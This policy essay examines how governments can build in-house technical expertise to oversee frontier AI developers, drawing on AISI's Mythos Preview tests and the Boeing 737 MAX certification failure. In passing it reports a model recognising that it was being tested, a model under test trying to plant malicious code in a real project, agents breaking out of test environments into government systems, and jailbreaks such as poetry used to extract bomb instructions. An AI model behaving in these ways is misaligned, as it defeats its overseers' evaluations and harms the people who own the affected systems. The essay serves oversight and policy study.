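# Building Government Expertise to Oversee AI Developers

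## Government bodies that oversee AI developers and the expertise they lack

Writers on AI policy use the term "frontier developers" for the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, Britain, the United States and the European Union have each set up a public body to study what these companies build and what harm it could do. All three bodies are part of the civil service, the permanent government staff who keep their posts when ministers change. The British body began under a Conservative prime minister and has continued under Labour ones.

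Their common difficulty is that companies know far more about their products than the officials who check them. In 2023 most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that had built them, and no government could verify the results, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of Britain's testing body. Officials now test many models themselves, but companies still control much of what outsiders see. At a hearing in November 2026, the Labour MP Liam Byrne told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, according to his transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

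One remedy is in-house expertise, the technical knowledge of people the government employs and directs, rather than advice it buys or receives. On 29 November researchers at the AI Security Institute, the British testing body, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. He read two passages of the letter to MPs at the same hearing the next day. He had also questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The letter gave him an estimate from his own staff, who do not sell AI. Without it he would have depended much more heavily on the companies' own account of how worried to be. The researchers believed that on the current course AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to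 control them, but in the same sentence they called themselves "highly uncertain".

### The British, American and European bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body that tests frontier models. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Rishi Sunak's government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked it to evaluate advanced systems, do safety research, and pass information between companies, academics and governments. Its early evaluations were to cover misuse (such as help with cyberattacks or weapons), harms to society such as biased outputs, weak safeguards, and the chance that people lose control of a system. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the responsible minister, announced the present name. Its scope also changed. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded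 AI institute* quotes the government's statement that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and describes a new team for criminal misuse.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also belonged to a different department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, until Burnham's government broke that department up. *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026), dated 22 July 2026, set out the plan, which moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the central department that supports the Prime Minister. As of December 2026, the government's website lists the Cabinet Office as AISI's parent department. Documents from before the summer of 2026 will name the old department.

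AISI can only advise. Its founding paper states that it "is not a regulator", that it will not certify any system as safe, and that it bears no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. It also lacks statutory powers, which are powers granted by law, such as the power to demand documents from a company. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI therefore relies on developers' goodwill to see models before release, and gives an example of how fragile this arrangement can be. In September 2026, according to Politico, the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access only after 17 days.

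When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a House of Lords exchange on the subject in June 2026. A peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch, including weaknesses that might let a user extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have the power to delay or prevent such a launch. The minister who replied confirmed that AISI had tested both models beforehand. If the peer's account is right, AISI had the expertise to find the weaknesses but no authority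 over the release.

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the US Commerce Department. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes that change as a shift of emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. The body took its current name later in 2026, when the federal government replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term that some experts consider more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*).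 Most writing about the body still uses one of its older names.

CAISSI, too, mainly tests and advises. Stanciuc explains that under a 2026 executive order, the government asks developers to submit new models for review but does not require testing. CAISSI also works with the national laboratories to evaluate, using classified data, whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and it brings companies and outside experts together to agree on good practice. Its director resigned in July 2026 after about three months in the post.

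The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the EU AI Office in early 2024 within its department for digital policy. The Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, whereas AISI and CAISI have no law to enforce. Since August 2026 the Commission, working through the Office, has been able to demand documents from model developers and fine those that break the rules. The EU's position is the opposite of Britain's in the Fable 5 case. The Office can require a developer to hand over its test records, but that right is of little use unless someone on the staff can tell a thorough test from a poor one.

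### How the gap arose

Governments have sometimes had expertise in a technology before the companies they regulate. The US government, for example, developed the basic technology of nuclear power itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission took over the laboratories of the wartime bomb programme in 1947, and until 1954 American law did not let private companies own a reactor. Congress later created a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in 1975 and took over the old commission's regulatory staff.

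With frontier AI the order is reversed. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the US government was directly involved in funding and developing earlier emerging technologies, whereas private companies hold the critical information about frontier AI. Public money did pay for a good deal of early AI research, much of it through the US defence research agency DARPA, and university groups built most of the notable machine-learning systems until about the mid-2010s. Then the cost of training rose beyond what a university or an ordinary research grant could cover, and the leading work and the researchers moved to companies that could afford it. Little of the later work, the large training runs behind today's models, took place in a government laboratory or on a government contract, so no group of officials learned to train such models by doing it.

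Companies also had reasons not to share what they learned. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology blamed the "insight gaps" between industry, government and the public on technical complexity, competitive pressure, legal issues and safety concerns. It added that even developers who wanted to share information with government had no clear way to do so.

Governments do know things about weapons that no AI company does. CSET gives the example of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile, which evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. A company cannot easily do this alone, because judging whether a model's answer would help someone build a bomb requires classified knowledge. But such knowledge is a small part of what an overseer needs, and it helps little in judging whether a model is deceiving its testers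 or whether a company's safeguards will hold.

Nuclear regulators had technical knowledge early on, but their oversight is not a model to copy. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and its critics argued that it put promotion first. That was a large part of why Congress split the agency. The critics were describing what is usually called regulatory capture, in which an overseer drifts towards serving the industry it oversees. AI bodies face a different form of this risk, because the quickest way for a government to learn what frontier developers know is to hire from them. The AI Security Institute lists a chief technology officer who used to lead a team at OpenAI, and a chief scientist and a research director who between them have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

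Research moved into companies and took the knowledge with it, but governments also had few people able to follow that research from outside, partly because of how they hire. Britain is the clearest case. Its modern civil service descends from the Northcote–Trevelyan report of 1854, which proposed recruiting able young people by general examination and promoting them from within. In 1968 an official inquiry under Lord Fulton complained that the service was still based on the idea of the gifted all-rounder, and that scientists and engineers rarely got the responsibility their work deserved. Officials who move between policy areas every few years become good at working with ministers and Parliament, but few of them have trained a neural network.

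This explanation fits the United States less well, because the federal government classifies its posts by occupation and NIST has employed physicists and chemists since 1901. A better explanation for the United States is the government's focus on purchasing. In *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience* (2024), Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, told a Senate committee that from the 1960s, and especially in the 1990s, leaders of both parties treated the digital revolution as a change in the tools government buys. The government therefore developed elaborate rules for buying software when it could have hired people who understood it. Pahlka notes that federal procurement is itself about as specialised and mysterious to a layperson as the inside of an AI model, so in her view the government was able to develop deep expertise but did so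 in the wrong subject.

Her best illustration is a meeting about cloud computing, a service that lets customers rent computing power and pay only for what they use. Jez Humble, an engineer at 18F, a team of technologists within the federal government, wanted to buy some, and the contracting officer needed to know how much. Humble explained that the point of the service was not having to know in advance. After more than two hours of discussion, the officer told him that in contracting, the government orders 100 sandbags and gets 100 sandbags. Humble eventually got his cloud services, but on worse terms than a private customer would have had, and he spent most of his time in government on disputes like this.

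Pahlka also describes how outsourcing software affects what an agency knows over time. In what she calls the project model, an agency writes its requirements and a contractor brings in a team to build the software. Most of the team then leaves, taking with it what it learned. In her alternative, the product model, a small core team stays for years and directs the contractors. She lists "constant loss of knowledge" among the marks of the project model and "constantly growing understanding" among those of the product model. In her testimony she argues from experience, with graphs she describes as fictional but representative, and she addresses the government's use of AI in public services, not its oversight of AI companies. Her argument extends fairly easily to oversight, though, because an agency that has outsourced its software for decades has few engineers of its own to reassign when a new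 technology needs watching.

The gap need not be permanent. AISI has more than a hundred technical staff, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with drawing top technical people into government for less than private-sector salaries. But such people are scarce and have other offers, and a government can also get knowledge from elsewhere. It could rely on the developers' own tests, turn to university researchers, or wait for journalists to find what has gone wrong. It could also pay a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside both government and the developer that tests models, such as METR or Apollo Research. Does oversight of frontier developers need experts inside government at all, and if so, how can a government recruit and keep them?

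## Deciding which oversight work government must do itself

Overseeing an AI developer involves six jobs, and a government does not need to do all of them with its own staff. The first three are noticing that a model poses a new risk, measuring that risk (for instance, by testing how well the model can break into a computer network), and checking the developer's claims about its own tests and safeguards. The other three are deciding how much risk is acceptable, making the company act on that decision, and informing the public.

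Companies know their models best, because they see them before anyone else does and have the engineers and computing power to test them. But they are not independent, since reporting a serious problem in their own product may lose them sales. University researchers have no such conflict and publish what they find. Academics in Italy, for example, used poetry to get an AI model to give bomb-related instructions, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But academics mostly have to work on models that are already public, and they know less about those than they used to. In testimony on openparliament.ca, David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, told Canadian MPs that until perhaps five years earlier, companies published most of their research. They have since stopped this practice, which helped outsiders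 audit the systems.

Third-party evaluators have specialist skills and often see models before release. But they need the developer's invitation, and the developer can limit what they publish, as Anthropic did with the evidence that Liam Byrne raised in Parliament. Journalists run few tests, but insiders talk to them. In September 2026, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Anthropic had not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

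The civil service starts with less skill than the companies, but it can acquire some. The New York Times reports that AISI's red team, the staff who attack models to find their weak points, got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. AISI has no AI product to sell, it can handle state secrets, and Parliament could give it legal powers. It has less access than a company does, because developers do not tell its researchers how they train their best models. Its work is also less secure than its official status suggests, because a minister can change what it works on, as happened in 2025 when it stopped working on bias.

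| Job | Companies | Academia | Third-party evaluators | Media | Civil service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a risk | First to see it; may keep quiet | Good on public models, blind to unreleased ones | Good where developers let them in | Good when insiders talk | Needs early access; knows what hostile states and criminals are doing |
| Measuring it | Best access and most computing power | Skilled, but slow and short of computing power | Skilled and quick | Very limited | Skilled if it can recruit; can use classified knowledge |
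| Checking a developer's claims | Not independent | Independent, with little access | Depends on the developer's goodwill | Can expose a false claim, can rarely test one | Independent of sales; access varies with the law |
| Deciding what is acceptable | Does so by default where no law applies | Advice only | Advice only | Can apply pressure | Acts for ministers who answer to voters |
| Compelling action | Only over its own products | None | None, unless a law requires its approval | Embarrassment | Strong, but only with a law behind it |
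| Informing the public | Chooses what to publish | Open by habit | Contracts may restrict it | Widest reach | Credible, but keeps some findings secret |

Only government can bind a company that disagrees, so deciding what is acceptable and forcing companies to act are government's job almost by definition. It is less obvious that a government needs its own staff for noticing, measuring and checking, which others can do and sometimes do better.

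### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. In a few weeks it had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times. Anthropic gave the model to 11 large partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

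Anthropic was the first to notice the risk, and governments learned of it because Anthropic told them. It is hard to see how anyone else could have noticed first, because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February, according to its system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the company gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, and briefed senior US officials before the launch on what it could do in attack and defence.

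The claim still needed checking, because Anthropic had a commercial interest in a reputation for powerful models and sceptics suspected it of exaggerating. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other tests used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker must carry out a long sequence of steps. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a 32-step attack on a company, from first reconnaissance to full control of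 the network, which the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI said it could not tell from these results whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target, because its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The model also failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, though it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections. A month later AISI tested a newer version, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

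AISI could interpret a single model's score quickly because it had been running similar tests since 2023. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. An evaluator hired for one launch would have had no earlier results of its own for comparison.

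*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separates finding software flaws from exploiting them, a distinction Anthropic's announcement had blurred. Epoch combined about fifteen sets of test results and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent confidence interval, 3 to 13 months). Most of those tests measured exploitation, and the evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 262 per cent above their 2025 level in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and the rise may partly reflect the extra searching this allowed. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools.

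Epoch AI's review is good evidence that an independent group can do valuable checking without official status. It is also evidence that such groups rely on others for data. Several of the review's inputs were AISI's published results, and others came from developers' reports. In early comparisons, Mythos Preview had seemed little better than GPT-5.5, partly because some testers had used an earlier version of it. That assessment changed after groups including AISI tested the version that partners received.

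Some important evidence stayed with Anthropic. The company reported that in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be being tested. An outsider who sees only a model's answers could easily miss this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that test results are a weaker basis for policy if models can tell when they are being tested.

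On the published cyber tests, AISI probably contributed little that a private body could not have. OpenAI has fifteen cyber ranges of its own, and the security company Irregular has built a comparable test that several developers use. AISI's advantages were its independence and its position inside the state. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises organisations on defending against cyberattacks, so its findings can quickly become official advice.

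The case for government doing the work itself is stronger when the work requires classified knowledge, and the best public example is nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the US nuclear weapons agency, was testing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by late 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After a year of such tests in a secure environment, the agency listed signs that a conversation concerns weapons rather than nuclear energy or medicine, at a level of secrecy that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic. The company used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. On several hundred artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms, though in real use it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the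 Middle East. Anthropic's engineers could build the classifier, but they needed officials to tell them what to look for and to confirm that the labels were right.

The US Commerce Department's testing body does similar work on a larger scale. By May 2026, the body, then still called CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings. But the public sees little of this work. For example, Anthropic did not disclose the findings of the first nuclear tests, so readers have to rely on both parties' assurances that the arrangement works.

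Anthropic alone decided to hold Mythos Preview back. It noted in the system card that its own safety policy did not require this, and a rival with the same test results could have released the model. Anthropic also acknowledged that its assessments increasingly rested on "subjective judgments" and that its staff had found oversights late in the process that could have led them to underestimate the model. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, but found it "alarming" that developers looked set to build superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry.

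One company also could not deal with the consequences alone. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and Anthropic reported that the difficulty had shifted from finding them to verifying, disclosing and repairing them all.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Governments have been handing oversight to companies for much longer in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Federal agencies have let private individuals do part of the examining and testing since the 1920s, according to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias 2021), a report for Congress's research service. In 2005 the FAA set up the present system, Organization Designation Authorization, in which a manufacturer such as Boeing keeps a unit of employees who approve designs on the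 FAA's behalf. Boeing pays these employees, but they are legally distinct from the company when they act for the FAA.

The reasoning behind this was sensible. If company engineers handle routine approvals, the FAA's own engineers can concentrate on whatever is new or critical to safety. Congress generally wanted more delegation, and a law it passed in October 2018, before the first 737 MAX crash later that month, directed the FAA to make full use of it.

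The MAX was a new version of an aircraft the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its larger engines, mounted further forward, affected how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor to measure the angle of the nose, although the plane carried two. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down. If the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS reset after five seconds and pushed the nose down again. Two aircraft crashed after this happened, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, and 346 people on board died.

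The sequence of events largely explains what the FAA missed. Boeing changed the design of MCAS in March 2016, after the first test flight. In September 2016 the FAA delegated approval of the flight control computer, including the MCAS logic, to Boeing. This was one of the most important approvals on the aircraft, and the FAA delegated it without understanding what it covered. The agency certified the aircraft in early 2017 and received a full account of how MCAS worked only in January 2019, during a review that followed the first crash.

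Boeing's delegates had information that would have helped the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) documents four cases in which delegates failed to represent the FAA's interests. In 2013, one delegate agreed to a plan not to describe MCAS as a "new function", because Boeing feared higher costs, closer scrutiny and more pilot training. Four delegates knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, with a result the pilot called "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA. In 2016, another delegate asked within Boeing, but did not ask the FAA, what would happen if a sensor failed or MCAS activated repeatedly. This is what later brought down both planes.

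In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the delegates who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee acknowledged that delegates who stayed silent did not always break a rule.

The findings of the Department of Transportation's inspector general support the main points of the House report, a harshly worded document by Democratic staff. The inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident, and that the system did not make the delegates independent enough. The inspector general also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. That seems to me the most useful finding for anyone designing a new system, because it means better compliance would not have caught the problem. The FAA office that watched Boeing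 had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation, and its engineers struggled to both certify aircraft and supervise the delegates.

More staff would not have been enough. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, for example on lightning protection for the 787. After the first MAX crash, the FAA's analysts estimated that the fleet would suffer about 15 crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not change the software. The agency still let the planes fly with a new procedure for pilots, which it thought would contain the risk until July 2019, but the second crash came that March. The FAA's experts had estimated the danger, and the agency accepted too much of it. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing even influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of pilots' reaction times when the agency was recertifying the aircraft.

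In December 2020, Congress changed the terms on which the FAA delegates work, deleting an instruction to "delegate fully" to manufacturers, according to legal notes on CustomsMobile. The FAA may no longer delegate work on safety-critical features, such as flight controls, until it has verified the assumptions about how people will react, according to a summary from Senator Cantwell's office. The FAA now approves and removes the delegates itself. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* reports that it must also appoint safety advisers to keep in touch with them. The Act made it illegal for a company to interfere with the delegates' work.

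Delegation continued, as Flying (2021) pointed out, and fixing it has been slow. The inspector general made 14 recommendations and lists two as still open. One of those two is for the FAA to update its rule on adding new technology to existing designs, which is how MCAS was approved. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* describes a later expert panel that made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing.

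### What government can delegate

The problem with the FAA's delegation to Boeing was that Boeing also influenced what the FAA thought needed attention. Boeing staff chose whether to present MCAS as new and whether to classify it as safety-critical, and those labels determined how closely the FAA looked. Delegation itself does not explain the crashes, since Boeing employees had approved parts of earlier 737s for years and the FAA has an excellent safety record overall.

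This suggests that a government can hand over a task if its own staff could recognise a bad answer and they decide what needs examining. They should take the task back whenever the product changes in a way they have not reviewed. Under this rule, the FAA could have let Boeing check the wiring of a familiar component, but not approve MCAS in September 2016, because nobody at the agency knew enough about the redesigned system to judge the result.

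For frontier AI, a government could pay an evaluator or a university to run a standard set of cyber tests, as long as its own staff choose the tests and can repeat a few of them. It could let a developer test its own safeguards and send officials to try to break a sample of them. Noticing risks should stay open to everyone, including journalists and company employees, but someone in government has to be able to tell a serious warning from a false alarm. Government itself must decide what is acceptable, compel action, and make the final judgement on a developer's claims. Informing the public is a shared job, but if a government relies on a company's account, it will leave out whatever the company left out.

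The rule leaves less room for delegation in AI than in aviation, where many tests have stayed the same for decades. In about a year, AI models went from solving no expert-level hacking exercises to solving most of them. AISI expects that test networks without defences will soon be so easy that they no longer separate the strongest models. A test that a government hands to a contractor may be nearly worthless within a year, and the officials most likely to notice are those who run such tests themselves. A government therefore probably needs to do a fair amount of hands-on testing to stay able to judge other people's work, even where a contractor could do the testing more cheaply.

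### Supervision and the alternatives to it

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Peter Wills proposes that a government with both expertise and power use supervision, a method from banking. Supervisors can see a company's private documents and interview its staff without first opening an investigation, and they can choose how to respond to what they learn. The law would require a company to accept supervision before training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. Officials might begin by spreading good safety practice from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a launch, require changes or, in extreme cases, withdraw a licence.

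Supervisors would also learn about capabilities that a company had discovered but not announced. They could have known about Mythos Preview in February, whether or not Anthropic chose to tell them. And they could wait to write detailed rules until they understood the technology better, which matters when rules may be out of date within a year.

Wills lists aviation among the fields where supervision is well established even though companies know more than officials. The 737 MAX complicates that example, because the FAA had broad authority over Boeing and, by the House committee's account, did not ask enough questions. Wills concedes that supervisors can become too deferential, particularly where industry pays much better, and that success depends on whom the agency hires. He also warns that their remit may keep growing, that they may use their discretion arbitrarily, and that the secrets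 they collect would attract hackers. He thinks careful design can manage these risks. The aviation record suggests that an agency can be well designed on paper and still become too deferential, so his proposal depends heavily on the quality and standing of the technical staff.

#### Private regulators that compete for clients

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a different division of labour in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete for business by finding better and cheaper methods. Officials would monitor the regulators and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

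Private regulators could pay market salaries and invest in new testing methods, and the government would need to understand outcomes but not master every technique. These regulators would also be more independent than Boeing's delegates, whose salaries and promotions depended on the company they were checking.

Developers might choose the most lenient private regulator. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere. Hadfield and Clark propose to address this through licensing, so that a regulator that is too lenient with its clients would lose the right to operate. This works well where failures are frequent and visible. For example, a government could compare accident rates for delivery robots and drop the regulator with the worst record. But licensing works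 badly for rare disasters, because lax and strict regulators would have the same clean record until a disaster happened. The government would have to judge their methods directly, which requires people who know how to test a frontier model. There are also very few frontier developers, so a private regulator might depend on one or two clients for most of its income.

Private regulators could still take on much of the routine measuring. Government experts would then evaluate those regulators instead of testing models themselves, but I doubt a government could do without such experts.

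#### Putting the burden of proof on companies

Krueger is sceptical that governments can match the companies' technical competence. He told an MP that this would be very difficult and take a long time, because investors' hopes for superintelligence let the companies pay far higher salaries. He would start by holding companies more accountable and regulating them more seriously. He also wants independent experts to see how a developer trained a model, what data it used and how it monitors use, as well as the model itself.

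A natural way to act on this is to require developers to show that a model is safe enough before they release it. Most countries regulate medicines this way. The manufacturer pays for the trials, and the drug stays off the market if the evidence is poor. The great advantage of such a rule is that uncertainty no longer favours release, as it does under voluntary testing, where a government that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous has no grounds to object.

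But somebody has to decide whether the case is convincing. The US drug regulator does not run the trials, but it employs thousands of people, many of whom read and challenge them. As Elias explains, an aircraft manufacturer that changes a design must also generally show that the change meets the safety rules. Boeing met that requirement for the 737 MAX because the FAA did not understand enough to reject what Boeing submitted. Evidence on frontier models may be even harder to assess, given how much Anthropic's own conclusions about Mythos Preview relied on staff opinion.

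Krueger's point about talent affects how ambitious a government should be. Reviewing a safety case takes fewer people than producing one, and a team that could never build a frontier model might still find the flaw in an argument that one is safe. A government that can recruit only a small group would get more oversight from it by reversing the burden of proof, so that developers must show their models are safe.

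#### The danger of a capable state

Other critics worry that government might become too capable. Officials who measure how well a model attacks networks also learn how to use it for attacks, and officials who can block a release can also punish a company they dislike. This fear has some basis. According to Platformer, the US government recently tried to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of defence work, after the company refused to change a Pentagon contract to permit mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A judge blocked the designation while the case continued. The discretion that Wills wants to give supervisors would let them apply the same pressure less visibly, such as by repeatedly requesting documents before a launch. Government testing can also cause trouble unintentionally. In July 2026, a model that AISI was testing tried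 to plant malicious code in a real software project.

The best reply is that a government without technical staff can still use contracts, trade controls and the criminal law, and it will use them with worse information. The dispute over Anthropic's contract, for example, did not require anyone who could test a model. Expert findings can also restrain officials. If a minister claims that a model is too dangerous to release, a judge or an MP can ask whether the government's own tests support the claim.

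That restraint depends on publication, and I think the critics' case is strongest here. AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, and its interim director in May 2026 had come from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In the United States, evaluators from across government may join the Commerce Department's tests, some of them in classified settings. An outsider cannot tell whether such a test led to a safer model or taught an agency how to use a dangerous one. The public is least able to check the work that only government can do because it requires secret knowledge. Separating the people who test models from those who buy or use them for military and intelligence purposes would reduce the danger, as would a right to challenge in court any order that stops a release. But separation would also make testing harder, because the testers need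 the intelligence agencies' knowledge of real attackers to know what to test for.

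## Working out how many staff and how much money are needed

A government that tests models itself can estimate how many staff it needs from the work it expects. It multiplies the number of tests per year by the person-weeks each test takes, then divides by the number of weeks one person works in a year. The inputs in the example below are assumptions, which planners should replace with local figures.

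Suppose developers release 20 models a year that are worth testing. The unit tests each one in five areas: hacking, chemical weapons, biological weapons, the strength of the safeguards, and the chance that people lose control of the model. If testing a model in one area takes three people three weeks, the work comes to 20 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 900 person-weeks a year. After holidays, illness and training, a person works about 44 weeks a year, so the unit needs 900 ÷ 44, or about 20 testers.

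Twenty releases is probably a little low. The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) first report on trends in frontier AI drew on tests of more than 30 models over two years, or about 15 a year, according to techUK's *The release of the International AI Safety Report 2026*. But AISI was new and still hiring when that period began. It also tests open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and some models need testing twice, as Mythos Preview did.

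### Staff beyond the testers

Besides testers, a unit needs researchers to invent new tests, because existing ones soon go out of date. It also needs engineers to build the software that runs the tests, policy staff to turn the results into advice a minister can use, and people who can drop other work when something goes wrong. For example, AI agents have broken out of test environments and got into government systems, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

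| Work | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 20 releases, 5 areas, 3 people for 3 weeks each | 20 |
| Research | 3 researchers for each of the 5 areas | 15 |
| Tool building | A fixed team of engineers | 8 |
| Incident response | 12 incidents a year, 4 people for 3 weeks each | 3 |
| Policy, legal, security and management | 1 person for every 4 above | 12 |
| Total | | 58 |

The number of test areas affects this total most. Doubling it raises the unit from 58 people to 103, because each new area needs its own researchers as well as testers. Doubling any one of the number of releases, the people per test or the weeks per test raises the total to 84. Doubling the researchers in each area raises it to 77, and doubling the tool builders raises it to 68.

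This helps planners somewhat, because ministers choose the areas but don't control how many models developers release. But areas are easy to add. The AI Security Institute gives seven examples of its research areas, including how AI might influence people's views and how society could become more resilient. Covering seven areas would take the example unit to 76 people. A government that can recruit only 40 would do better to cover three areas properly than to spread its staff across all seven.

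The length of a test is the hardest input to estimate. AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of one chatbot, but finding out whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being watched could take months. The unit would need 41 people if each test took one week and 84 if each took six weeks.

Staffing for the average workload also leaves the unit short when launches coincide. Testing one model in five areas occupies 15 people for three weeks, so 20 testers can handle one launch at a time. If two companies launch in the same fortnight, the unit needs 30. It could test fewer areas, publish its results late, or delay research and move its researchers onto testing. The last option is probably best, provided the researchers practise on real tests often enough to step in. Moving people between subjects works less well because a biologist cannot do a hacker's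 work, so when one member of a three-person team resigns, the unit loses a third of its capacity in that subject.

Estimating the budget also requires assumptions about the costs of staff and computing. If each person costs £150,000 a year, including pension, employer's taxes and office space, 58 people cost £8.7 million. The pay needed to attract them is a separate problem. If each of the 100 yearly tests uses £40,000 of computing and research uses another £6 million, computing costs £10 million, and the total is about £19 million. The cost of a test is very uncertain, because testers may let a model work for many hours and repeat the attempt many times. At £400,000 a test, the yearly total would be about £55 million, most of it for computing.

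### How the three existing bodies compare

Published budgets for these bodies mix yearly sums with multi-year totals, which can make the gaps between countries look much larger than they are.

| Sum | Period |
|---|---|
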